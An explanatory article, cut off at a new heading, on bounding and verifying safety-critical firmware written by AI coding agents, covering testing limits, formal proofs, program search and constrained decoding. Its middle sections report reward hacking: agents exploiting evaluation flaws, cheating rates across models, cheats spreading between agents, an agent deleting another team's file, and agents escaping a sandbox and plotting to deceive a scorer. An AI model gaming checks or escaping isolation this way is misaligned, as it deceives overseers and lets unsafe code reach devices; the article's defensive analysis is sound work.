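# Bounding and verifying code written by AI coding agents in safety-critical embedded software

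## What can be guaranteed about firmware that an AI agent wrote?

Firmware is the software inside a device that controls its hardware directly. It usually runs on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip with its own memory and pins that connect to sensors, motors, valves and switches. Infusion pumps, car brakes, boilers and flight controls depend on firmware. Much firmware has to meet real-time deadlines, so a correct answer is useless if it arrives late. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people.

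Coding agents now write some of this software. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs builds and tests, reads the results and repairs its own work, with little human help, until it decides to submit (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*). In 2025 the security company RunSafe surveyed more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) in critical infrastructure (Cox, 2025, *New RunSafe Security Report*). Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality* reports that 80.5% of them used AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production. Respondents probably read the questions loosely, since the second number is larger than the first, and RunSafe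 has a commercial interest in the results because it sells protection for this kind of software. Even so, the practice is real, and Texas Instruments, a large maker of microcontrollers, is adding an agent to its own programming environment (O’Shei, 2026, *Texas Instruments grounds coding agents in silicon docs*).

Agents can usually write firmware that compiles, meaning that it translates into machine instructions without errors, but getting it to work is harder. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 598 firmware tasks on emulated boards. With only a compiler for feedback, the agents produced code that compiled 99.7% of the time, but 19.9% of the code that compiled failed timed tests of the hardware's behaviour. In one case, an agent set the wrong bit when switching a light sensor to ultraviolet mode, so the sensor never changed mode and the ultraviolet reading stayed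 at zero. A working sensor also reads zero indoors, so the log looked normal. Once the agents could change the simulated inputs and observe the results, the pass rate across all models rose to 89.1%, and the best model reached 98.2%.

Those are averages over tasks, so they are weak evidence about the program in a particular pump. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that language models offer no formal guarantee that their code is correct. A guarantee has to come from outside the model, either from rules that limit what the agent may submit or from a check on what it submits.

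### A heater monitor

For example, an electric heater's firmware might include a thermostat that switches the heating element on and off, and a temperature monitor as a backup in case that control fails. A scheduler, the part of the firmware that starts each task at its set time, calls the monitor every 10 ms. The monitor reads the sensor and counts how many readings in a row have exceeded the limit. When the count reaches a fixed number N, the monitor shuts off the heater, overriding the thermostat. The counting prevents a single noisy reading from causing a shutdown.

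The heater must lose power within 500 ms if the temperature passes the limit and stays above it. In the worst case the temperature passes the limit just after a reading. The first high reading then comes 10 ms later and the Nth comes after 10 × N ms, so N can be at most 50. In C, the usual language for firmware:

```c
#define N 50

static int count = 0;       /* high readings in a row */

void monitor_step(void)     /* the scheduler calls this every 10 ms */
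{
    if (read_temp() > TEMP_LIMIT) {
        if (count < N) count = count + 1;
    } else {
        count = 0;
    }
    if (count >= N) heater_off();
}
```

A value of 50 uses up the whole half second and leaves no time for the code to run or the relay to open, so a careful engineer would pick a smaller number.

Designs like this are common in vehicles. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "timed monitor", a simplified version of the module in Scania trucks that warns the driver when steering fluid runs low. Scania's scheduler also calls its modules every 10 ms, and the monitor uses a counter to filter out brief disturbances, as the heater does. On a good reading, the monitor's counter decreases by one instead of resetting to zero like the heater's.

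### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee about a program has three parts. One is a property, a precise statement about the program's behaviour or form that is either true or false. Another is a model, which fixes what inputs can occur and how the hardware behaves. The remaining part is the trusted base: everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved, such as the checking tool, the compiler, and the match between the model and the real chip. The property and the model fit into one sentence:

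*For every input in I, under model M, the program has property P.*

The trusted base is what a person relies on in believing that sentence.

For the heater monitor, an input is a whole sequence of readings, because the count depends on past readings. I is the set of all such sequences that the sensor can produce. M contains the assumptions that the scheduler calls `monitor_step` every 10 ms, that no other code writes to `count`, and that `heater_off()` opens the relay. P could be the property that the monitor calls `heater_off()` whenever the last 50 readings all exceeded the limit.

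A claim that firmware is verified can't be tested unless it states P. "The firmware is verified" could mean that it shuts off the heater in time, or only that it never divides by zero. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) insists that a claim of dependability state both the properties and the assumptions about the environment that they depend on.

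The same committee cites the Ariane rockets to show what can happen when engineers overlook the assumptions. The guidance software was dependable in Ariane 4, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Something similar could happen to the heater on a smaller scale. If another firm moves the monitor to a board whose scheduler calls it every 20 ms, the same code with the same proof takes one second to cut the power.

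The trusted base is easier to forget because the claim that code passed an automatic check does not mention it. A company could make the same claim after running a script that prints "accepted" for every file. Whether the claim means anything depends on whether the tool is sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that lacks the property.

This definition does not depend on who wrote the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent has to try again. Amilon and colleagues similarly trust the requirements, specifications and tools but distrust the code, whether a junior engineer, a subcontractor or a language model wrote it. This approach works only if the agent cannot change the trusted parts. If it can loosen the specification until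 a failing proof passes, it becomes part of the trusted base, and the guarantee is then only as reliable as the agent's judgement.

### The properties that matter in firmware

Five kinds of property come up again and again, and they need quite different models.

- No crash or memory error. The program never writes past the end of an array, divides by zero or lets a number overflow its variable. These faults mean the same thing in every program, so a tool can look for them without knowing what the device is for.
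- Right output. For every history of inputs, the program computes what its specification demands. Here somebody has to write the specification first. For a single function it takes the form of a contract: what the function may assume when it starts and what it must deliver when it ends.
- Permitted interactions only. The program calls only the functions, and touches only the hardware, that its designers have allowed. The heater monitor needs `read_temp` and `heater_off` and has no business with anything else.
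- Deadline met. Each call finishes in time on the actual processor, which requires an upper bound on how long the code can take there.
- Safe physical outcome. The heater never gets hot enough to burn someone. This is what people care about, and the model for it has to include the element, the relay and the air around them.

A program can have some of these properties and lack others. Amilon and colleagues stress that proving a program's output is correct does not rule out a forbidden call, because the call may affect something the contract doesn't mention. In one of their examples, a faulty version of the timed monitor switches off another module's warning because one letter in a function name is wrong.

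Firmware can produce the right output and still lead to an unsafe outcome. García-Carrasco and colleagues include a heated chamber among their test tasks. The controller must heat below 47 °C, stop above 52 °C and never let the chamber pass 56 °C. Because the chamber responds to the heater with a delay, the controller must also switch off early, between 50 and 52 °C, if the temperature is climbing. Code that obeys both thresholds can still let the chamber pass 56 °C, so a proof that it obeys them would not guarantee that the chamber stays within its limit.

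### Why testing cannot give the strongest guarantees

Most teams rely on tests, and some rely on them more now that agents write the code. The programmer Robert C. Martin announced in July 2026 that he no longer read the code his agents wrote and relied on tests and quality measures instead, though he has since retreated from part of this. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) sees no reason in principle why such a process couldn't make fewer errors than people do, but adds that it would still make some.

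A passing test shows that the program gives the expected result for one sequence of inputs. Engineers can infer much more from tests of physical objects, because a beam that carries 100 kg and 200 kg will also carry 150 kg. Software has no such continuity, which is why the National Research Council's committee held that limited testing can rarely give compelling evidence about how software behaves under all conditions.

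Suppose an agent leaves `if (count < N)` out of the heater monitor and stores the count in an 8-bit variable, which holds values from 0 to 255. At the 256th high reading, after 2.56 seconds, the count wraps to zero. For the next half second the monitor does not call `heater_off()`, and if the thermostat is still signalling for heat, the element comes back on. Tests that hold the temperature high for two seconds all pass because they end before the count wraps.

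Agents do miss such cases. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that failed even though the agent could interact with the simulated hardware. In 34.9% of them, the agent tried only normal inputs and never the one that broke the program. In another 43.1%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that faulty code can pass the tests that agents write for themselves, which may cover a controller's two switching thresholds but skip the band between them.

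Long random testing under realistic conditions answers a different question, namely how often the program fails. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To conclude with 99% confidence that the true rate lies below λ, a tester needs this probability to be at most 0.01, which gives

T ≥ −ln(0.01) / λ ≈ 4.6 / λ.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) discusses the requirement that some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. For λ = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Ten thousand boards running in parallel would need more than fifty years. Testing is feasible for more modest targets, such as one failure in 100,000 hours, which would take a hundred boards a little over six months.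 But testing must start again whenever the code changes, and an agent can change it many times in an afternoon.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the classic treatment of this limit. A system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one unit until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Removing bugs until failures become rare does not solve this problem, because the last bugs cause failures least often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another team's data on one program and estimated that the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

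They also looked at redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the device takes a majority vote. The combined failure rate could be tiny if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found many more coincident failures than independence would allow. Programs written by agents that share an underlying model seem even less likely to fail independently. To guard against shared misunderstandings in their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had one agent write each simulated component, a second agent write its tests without seeing the code, and a model from a different family review both.

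Faster computers help only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, but the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is right then become sources of doubt. Zhao and colleagues checked 60 of their emulated results on physical boards and found that 59 agreed. In the remaining case, a cloned compass chip tolerated a mistake that the original chip's datasheet rules out. That is good agreement for a development tool, but it cannot support a claim about failures as rare as one in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

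A proof avoids the problem because it makes no claim about rates. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli call it "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". For the heater monitor, a few lines of reasoning show that `count` always stays between 0 and 50, because it starts at 0 and each call resets it, leaves it unchanged or adds one to a number below 50. This covers every possible history, including those longer than 2.56 seconds. The model and the trusted base could still be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini would treat such a proof as evidence about the probability that the program is perfect. In 2011, they complained that nobody kept records of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

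### Restricting the code and checking the code

One type of constraint, the search restriction, is a hard-coded rule that limits which programs the agent may write. It may confine the agent to a safer subset of C, forbid loops without a fixed bound, or list the functions that a module may call. Amilon and colleagues wrote such a list for the timed monitor, with five permitted outside functions and the order in which the module must call some of them. These rules concern the program's form, so their tool could check most of them in about fifteen seconds or less on real truck modules. However, they don't check whether the program does what it is meant to do. A heater monitor with N set to 500 calls only permitted functions and contains no loops, but it lets the heater run for five seconds.

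The other family checks the code after the agent has written it, without restricting what the agent writes. Its strongest form is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program has a stated property for every input and state that the formal model covers. A person writes the property as a contract, a tool turns the contract and the code into logical formulas, and a prover tries to establish them. The monitor with N = 500 would fail because it cannot be proved to cut the heater after 50 high readings. A correct program can also fail if the prover runs out of time. When Amilon and colleagues had two older language models write the steering-fluid module, the prover reached its ten-minute limit on every version they reported, although it had proved the Scania engineers' own version in about eight seconds. Such a timeout does not show whether the code is correct. For a second module,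 which controls a gearbox, the prover verified code from both models. Specifying each module and getting the engineers' version through the checks took about two person-weeks, and the steering-fluid module is 88 lines long.

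## How does learned program search work, and what does it mean for guarantees?

When a tool rejects an agent's heater monitor and the agent rewrites it and tries again, the agent is searching for a program. Researchers built such searches long before language models existed. Each search has a space of programs it can produce, a way to propose candidates from that space, a checker or score to evaluate each candidate, and feedback that influences the next proposal. In learned program search, a trained model proposes or ranks the candidates, and a test, score or proof selects among them.

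A coding agent searches over any text it can write into the project's files, unless a restriction such as a fixed grammar narrows that space. The language model proposes code, the compiler and tests check it, and the agent uses their error messages as feedback. The guarantees on the result depend mostly on the checker, and the main systems have used very different checkers.

### Enumeration, counterexamples and random changes

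The simplest way to propose programs is to list them all. In 1987 Henry Massalin described a superoptimizer, a tool that looks for the best sequence of machine instructions to replace an existing one. It tried sequences in order of length and picked the first that matched the original on a set of test cases. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) notes that Massalin's search reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only by limiting the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. Even 12 kinds allow 12¹², or about nine trillion, sequences of that length, before counting the data that each instruction works on.

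In counterexample-guided synthesis, an engineer writes a program with gaps, and a solver fills them so that the program passes every test collected so far. A checker then either proves the result correct or returns an input on which it fails. That input becomes a new test that the solver's next attempt must pass.

Suppose an engineer leaves the value of N open in the heater monitor. The specification requires a shutdown after 50 high readings in a row and forbids one after fewer than 40. The solver might first try N = 60. The checker returns a run of 50 high readings that causes no shutdown, and this test rules out every value above 50. If the solver then tries N = 20, the checker might return a run of 39 high readings that causes a shutdown, which rules out every value below 40. The remaining values, 40 to 50, all meet the specification, so the solver's next try will be correct.

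STOKE, by Schkufza and colleagues, makes random changes to a sequence of instructions instead of trying to cover the whole space of possible programs. Each change replaces an instruction or the data it works on, or swaps two instructions. STOKE scores each candidate by adding up the wrong bits in its output over a set of tests and, once the search starts optimizing for speed, an estimate of its running time. It always keeps a change that lowers the score. It keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is 0.1, so it still accepts a candidate that is worse by 10 units 37% of the time. Accepting some worse candidates helps the search move on from a program that no single change can improve.

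STOKE uses tests only to guide the search and relies on a validator for the final decision. The validator turns the old and new programs into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state makes their results differ. The validator could handle well under 100 candidates a second, while an emulator ran nearly 500,000 tests a second. STOKE therefore calls the validator only when a candidate passes every test, and if the proof fails, the prover's counterexample becomes a new test. For a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE found code 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's fully optimized output and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

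The validator treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that gives equal results for equal inputs. This can make it reject a correct program but never accept a wrong one. The validator also assumes that programs address the stack, a region of working memory, in one particular way, and it can't handle loops.

### Learning what to propose

*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) kept STOKE's cost function but trained how it proposes changes to a program. STOKE had picked its moves, instructions and data with fixed probabilities. The new version used records of earlier searches to adjust those probabilities, so that a search with a limited number of steps would end with a better program. It could still check correctness with either the validator or test cases.

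DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) also searched sequences of machine instructions, mainly for short routines that sort a few numbers. It used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to build a program one instruction at a time, with rewards based on how many test inputs the program handled correctly and how fast it ran. For some of these routines, testing can be as conclusive as proof. Code that only compares and moves three numbers behaves the same way on all inputs with the same ordering, so 13 tests cover every case, including ties. The heater monitor can't be tested exhaustively like this, because its input is a history of readings of any length.

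FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind published in January 2024, used a language model to write short Python functions inside a human-written program that otherwise stayed the same. The search stored the functions that scored well and put some of them into later prompts as examples, without retraining the model. One task was to find a large set of grid points with no three on a line, and FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known at the time. The checker only had to examine those 512 points, and the function that produced them did not have to work on any other input. Firmware, however, also has to work on inputs it has not yet received.

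AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to larger programs. Google DeepMind introduced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system that pairs Gemini language models with automated evaluators. The user describes the problem, supplies a starting program, which can be naive, and usually writes the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In each round, the models write modified versions of some of the better programs found so far. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores these, then adds only the top-ranked correct ones to its store of programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. To preserve variety, it can keep separate populations or favour programs that differ in length and complexity.

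A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms it had optimized were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. But "correct" here means whatever the evaluator measures, and a good evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

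Ordinary coding agents run a looser version of this loop, usually revising one program instead of keeping a population. Developers may also have trained an agent's underlying model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests. If so, the code that passed tests during training already influences what the agent proposes.

### AutoICE: evolving C code against a verifier

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the test score with a formal verifier. It starts from a requirement in ordinary language and evolves C code together with its contract, which is written in ACSL, a specification language for C. A tool called Frama-C then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. A candidate earns one point if it passes Frama-C's basic checks and another if the proof succeeds, and the search stops once a candidate earns both.

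The model first writes five candidates from prompts in different styles. It writes the C code before the contract because contracts are harder for models to write. The search then runs for up to five generations, keeping the two best candidates in each. To produce new candidates, the model takes two programs with their verification reports and improves one using ideas from the other. On average, half of the new programs get a further revision. The whole search takes at most about 40 model calls.

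In one example, the task was to find the largest number in an array. One candidate had valid syntax but lacked the condition that the array contain at least one element. Another included that condition but used symbols that ACSL does not have. After each was corrected using the other, Frama-C proved both programs.

Luo and colleagues tried ten models on 68 small tasks. In the best case, Frama-C verified 90.36% of AutoICE's attempts, compared with 85.36% for a simpler loop that used a similar number of model calls to repair a single program repeatedly. When they shortened the requirements to a description of what the function does, without the conditions that a proof needs, the abstract reports 88.33% for AutoICE and 65% for the simpler loop.

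The larger gap comes from a single model, DeepSeek-R1, run five times on each of 12 tasks. AutoICE succeeded in 53 of 60 runs and the simpler loop in 39. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks, AutoICE succeeded 50 times and the simpler loop 49 times, compared with 16 for a single attempt without feedback. At least for Gemini, the stronger model, nearly all of the gain came from the verifier's error reports rather than from evolution.

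A success in these figures means that Frama-C proved the code against a contract that the model itself wrote. AutoICE prompts the model to keep the code consistent with the requirement, but the score doesn't measure whether it does. A heater monitor whose contract states only that `count` stays between 0 and 50 would earn both points even if the code never called `heater_off()`.

### Why the generator can stay untrusted

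STOKE's multiplication routine can be trusted even though it was produced by random changes, because the validator would have rejected an incorrect program from any source. A sound checker gives the same guarantee even if an attacker wrote the program.

In the 1990s, George Necula turned this argument into a working method called proof-carrying code, which lets a computer safely run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. If someone alters the code on the way, the check will usually fail and the computer will reject the package. If the check passes, the altered code still obeys the policy.

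Necula and Peter Lee first applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. The supplier must find the proof, which is hard, but the recipient can check it mechanically. An agent that writes a heater monitor could be the supplier, and the manufacturer the recipient. Kleppmann adds that a proof checker is a small, verified piece of code, so this part of the trusted base is small.

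A sound checker does not guarantee that the search will succeed. The agent may use up its budget without finding a program that passes, which leaves the manufacturer without a monitor but does not give it a wrong one. The checker also has to be sound for very unusual programs. A bug in the checker that no human programmer would trigger might do no harm for years, but a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever passes is much more likely to trigger it.

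### When the checker accepts wrong programs

Most agents work against tests, and tests are rarely sound. The heater monitor with an 8-bit counter is wrong, yet it passes every two-second test. To see what this does to a search, let p be the chance that a candidate is right and accepted, and q the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The search discards everything else and tries again. If candidates are independent, the chance that the first accepted program turns up on try k and is wrong equals (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × q. Adding this up over all k gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong:

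q / (p + q).

The number of tries has dropped out. The table shows what happens with some invented values.

| Case | p | q | Wrong share of accepted programs | Average tries until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 0.02 | 0.001 | 4.8% | 48 |
| Harder task, same tests | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 67% | 667 |
| Harder task, better tests | 0.0005 | 0.000025 | 4.8% | 1,905 |
| Harder task, sound checker | 0.0005 | 0 | 0% | 2,000 |

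In the second row, the tests let wrong programs through no more often than before, but most accepted programs are wrong because right programs have become rarer. More computing power doesn't lower the share that are wrong. With 1,000 tries at the harder task, the search has a 78% chance of finding something to submit, but two out of three submissions will be wrong. To bring that share back to 4.8%, the tests would have to let through forty times fewer wrong programs. This matters for firmware because engineers would most like help with the hardest modules, where a model is least likely to be right.

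The formula treats q as fixed, but optimizing for acceptance can raise it, because search favors programs with good scores and some wrong programs score very well. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right on every test, and STOKE's cost function rates it as almost perfect. The validator would still reject it, but a search whose only check allowed one wrong bit per test would accept it.

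Training could make this worse. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, even if the program was wrong. A correct heater monitor and a correct compass driver have little code in common, but the same way of fooling a test program might work for both. A model could therefore learn to fool tests more easily than it learns to write correct programs, and q would rise faster than p.

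In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Outside users found that some of the reported speedups were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system was optimizing for speed, which a program can gain by skipping part of the work.

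### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies an automatic check without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures this behaviour for 20 models. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

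These estimates are far too rough to give the 95% figure one would want for a safety argument. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 alone. The rates also differ from q. Gray Swan counts agents that overstep a boundary, such as one that freed up space in a shared store by deleting a file another team was using. It does not count honest mistakes that the tests miss as cheating, but q includes them.

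Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured both quantities in the formula, though for cybersecurity tasks instead of firmware. Across 22 models, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If every pass without cheating counts as right, p is 0.261 and q is 0.154, so 37.1% of the passes were not real solutions. Instructions against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat, from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest version, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that version. Prompt instructions can therefore lower q, but they can't guarantee that q is zero the way a sound checker does.

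The true rates may also be higher than the measured ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search the records of its own evaluations for cheating. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Cheating can also spread between agents, which breaks the formula's assumption that candidates are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

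Vaid studied teams of agents, not evolutionary search. But FunSearch and AlphaEvolve by design show the model earlier high-scoring programs, so a cheat that gets into the store could influence many later candidates. A manufacturer that finds a cheat would do well to reject it and also remove it from everything the agents can read.

STOKE's approach also suits firmware agents: fast tests can guide the search, and a sound checker can decide what to accept. Keeping the agent from changing the contract or the checker requires strong isolation. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment, while about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If an agent could otherwise reach the checker, the trusted base includes both the checker and the barrier between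 them.

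## What do hard-coded limits on the code guarantee?

A search restriction can guarantee something about every program an agent might submit, before the agent has written any of them. Engineers first define a restricted language L, a set of programs picked out by rules about their text, and prove that every program in L has some property P. They then block everything outside L. Whatever gets through has P, because

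if L ⊆ {programs with P}, and the search returns only members of L, then the search returns only programs with P.

As with a sound checker, the guarantee holds no matter who or what wrote the program. Engineers do the hard part, the proof about L, only once. A tool then only has to test whether each new program belongs to L, which can be as simple as searching for a banned word.

### Termination and stack use

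Holzmann's *Power of Ten* (2006), written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is a set of ten rules for safety-critical C. One rule requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily prove. Another bans recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Together, these two rules guarantee that every function call eventually ends.

The proof starts with the functions that call no others. Some must exist, because without recursion no chain of calls can return to a function already in it. If a loop in one of these functions runs at most B times and its body takes at most s steps each time, the loop takes at most B × (s + 1) + 1 steps, counting one step for each test of the loop's condition. Applying this from the innermost loop outwards gives a finite bound for the whole function. A function that calls only functions bounded in this way also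 has a finite bound, because each call adds a known maximum number of steps. The same reasoning applies to each caller in turn, up to the function that the scheduler starts.

The heater monitor itself has no loops, but the sensor code beneath it might. A typical `read_temp` asks the chip to measure a voltage and then waits:

```c
while (!adc_ready()) { }    /* wait for the measurement */
```

If the measuring circuit breaks, this loop never ends and the monitor never shuts off the heater. The loop rule blocks this code, so the agent has to write a version that stops after, say, 1,000 tries and returns an error. Someone still has to decide what the monitor should do without a reading.

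A program that terminates can still be far too slow. *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, a critique of Holzmann's rules, gives the example of ten nested loops. If each loop runs a billion times, the innermost statement runs 10⁹⁰ times. At a nanosecond per run, the program takes about 3 × 10⁷³ years.

The ban on recursion also makes it possible to calculate how much stack a program needs. Each running function keeps its local variables on the stack. On a small microcontroller, a stack that grows too far can overwrite other data, such as the monitor's `count`. If frame(f) is the space that function f needs for itself, the total for f and everything it calls is

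S(f) = frame(f) + the largest S(g) among the functions g that f calls.

If `monitor_step` needs 16 bytes, `read_temp` 24 and `heater_off` 8, the monitor needs 16 + 24 = 40 bytes. Only the larger of the two calls counts, because the program frees the space for one before it makes the other. Interrupts need extra space because they can start another function at any moment.

With recursion, the formula would refer to itself. AdaCore's *The GNATstack Tool* describes a tool that does this calculation and lists other conditions for an accurate result. The code must have no local variables of varying size and no indirect calls, which use a stored address instead of a function's name. The tool also needs information about everything the program calls. In AdaCore's *Examples*, a short program breaks all these conditions, and the tool labels its result as not accurate.

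Holzmann also bans dynamic memory allocation after start-up, so a running program may not request more memory. The program then needs memory only for its fixed variables and its stack, and engineers can calculate the size of both before shipping the device.

### Templates and domain-specific languages

The strictest restrictions leave the agent only a few values to fill in. An engineer could write the heater monitor once as a template and let the agent choose the sensor, the temperature limit and a value of N from 1 to 45. If the engineer proves the template correct for all 45 values, every monitor the agent can produce will call `heater_off()` by the 45th high reading in a row. Looser restrictions rarely guarantee how the code will behave. But the agent could still set the limit to 900 °C, and it can't build anything the engineer did not foresee.

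A domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of task, gives the agent more freedom. Control engineers often use a language such as Simulink or SCADE to draw a system as a diagram of connected blocks, which a code generator translates into C. SCADE has no pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), so an agent writing in it can't make a pointer error.

The code generator then becomes part of the trusted base. MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes coding guidelines for critical systems, warns that generators can produce C with undesirable features, including some whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined. It suggests judging generated code by criteria similar to those for handwritten code. It also notes that some modelling languages are defined much less precisely than others, so the meaning of a diagram may be unclear.

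### Blocking disallowed tokens

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software running the model draws one at random. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) explains constrained decoding, which adds a check to each draw. The software tests whether the text so far, plus the new token, could still be extended into a valid program. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and draws again. The model may stop only when the program is complete and valid, so every program it finishes is valid.

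An ordinary compiler can't perform this test because it checks only complete programs. Earlier systems could test partial programs against a grammar, the rules for how symbols may follow one another. Mündler and colleagues added type rules, which specify the kinds of value each operation accepts, for a large part of TypeScript. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` needs text and `num` holds a number. The unconstrained model continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile, but under the constraint it produced `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. On writing and translation tasks, the method more than halved compilation errors and raised the number of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5%.

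*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same constraint on the same six models and found that it usually reduced the number of working programs. In one setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The difference was statistically significant in all but two settings.

They blame the constraint for blocking valid programs. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that is defined further down the file, but the constraint didn't allow this. In one task, the unconstrained model called `isPalindrome` and defined it later. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then completed the name as `isNaN`, an unrelated built-in function. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens.

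The same thing could happen in firmware. For example, a constraint might let the heater monitor call only `read_temp` and `heater_off`. If the model starts to write `heater_log()` to record a single high reading, the only ending the constraint permits after `heater_` is `off`. The resulting monitor makes only permitted calls, but it shuts off the heater after one noisy reading.

Masking can distort a model's choices even when the grammar blocks no valid program. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, for a total of 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings. If a model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, each valid one should have probability 1/17. But masking checks only whether the next token is valid. Both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so the model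 picks 0 half the time. The mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

Özgü and colleagues correct this with a small extra model that estimates how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. By a standard measure, this brought the results four to five times closer to the right probabilities, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking. The extra model only adjusts the probabilities of permitted tokens, so the guarantee remains. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs.

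A simpler method is to let the model write freely and reject any invalid program at the end. The accepted programs have the same guarantee and keep their relative probabilities. In the five-digit example, this takes 32/17, or about 1.9, tries on average. Longer programs would need far more tries if the model started again each time, but a coding agent can read the error message and fix the fault.

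Whether masking is worthwhile depends on the model. With a complete grammar for TOML, a configuration file format, Biagiola and colleagues raised the exact matches of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, the most capable model they tested, stayed at 62.5% because it already made almost no syntax errors. When they also banned the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't affect the meaning, Qwen's score fell to 1.9%. They did not test the larger models behind the leading agents, which probably have even less to gain from a syntax mask, since agents with a compiler already produce code that nearly always compiles.

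### Safe subsets of a language

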